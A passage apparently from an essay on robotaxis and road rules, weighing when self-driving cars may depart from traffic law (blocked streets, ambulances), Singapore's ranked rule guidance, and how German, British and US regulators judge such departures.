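The threat doesn't have to be physical, however. Fox's response to the consultation allows for other unpleasant consequences, and another respondent suggested increasingly insistent sounds, or even a spray of water. The inequality also leaves out courtesy, which is why most pedestrians let cars through. Only much stronger evidence that robotaxis get stuck would justify programming them to take a real chance of hitting someone, particularly since a blind or deaf person might not know they were meant to move.

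These arguments mainly support tolerating departures that help other people and add little danger, as in the ambulance and blocked-street cases. They give little support to speeding or rolling stops, which mostly benefit the people in the car.

Legislatures can write much of that tolerance into law. Singapore took a step in this direction in January 2019, with technical guidance that ranks road rules by importance, putting safety first and traffic flow second. One of its examples is crossing double white lines to overtake an illegally parked car. Insurers told the Law Commissions that they didn't want a separate code for machines, because it would confuse other road users. An exception for blocked lanes needn't be separate, since Britain's already covers human drivers.

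Written exceptions will still miss some cases, such as when Brooks could leave a closed street only by driving the wrong way. Someone then has to use judgement, and the four regimes give that job to different people. In Germany, a supervisor decides before the car moves. In Britain and California, a regulator can decide afterwards whether a departure matters, and NHTSA can step in anywhere in the US if it finds an unreasonable risk. A company that wants its cars to improvise has more freedom where the judgement comes afterwards, but it also risks the regulator disagreeing with what the car did.
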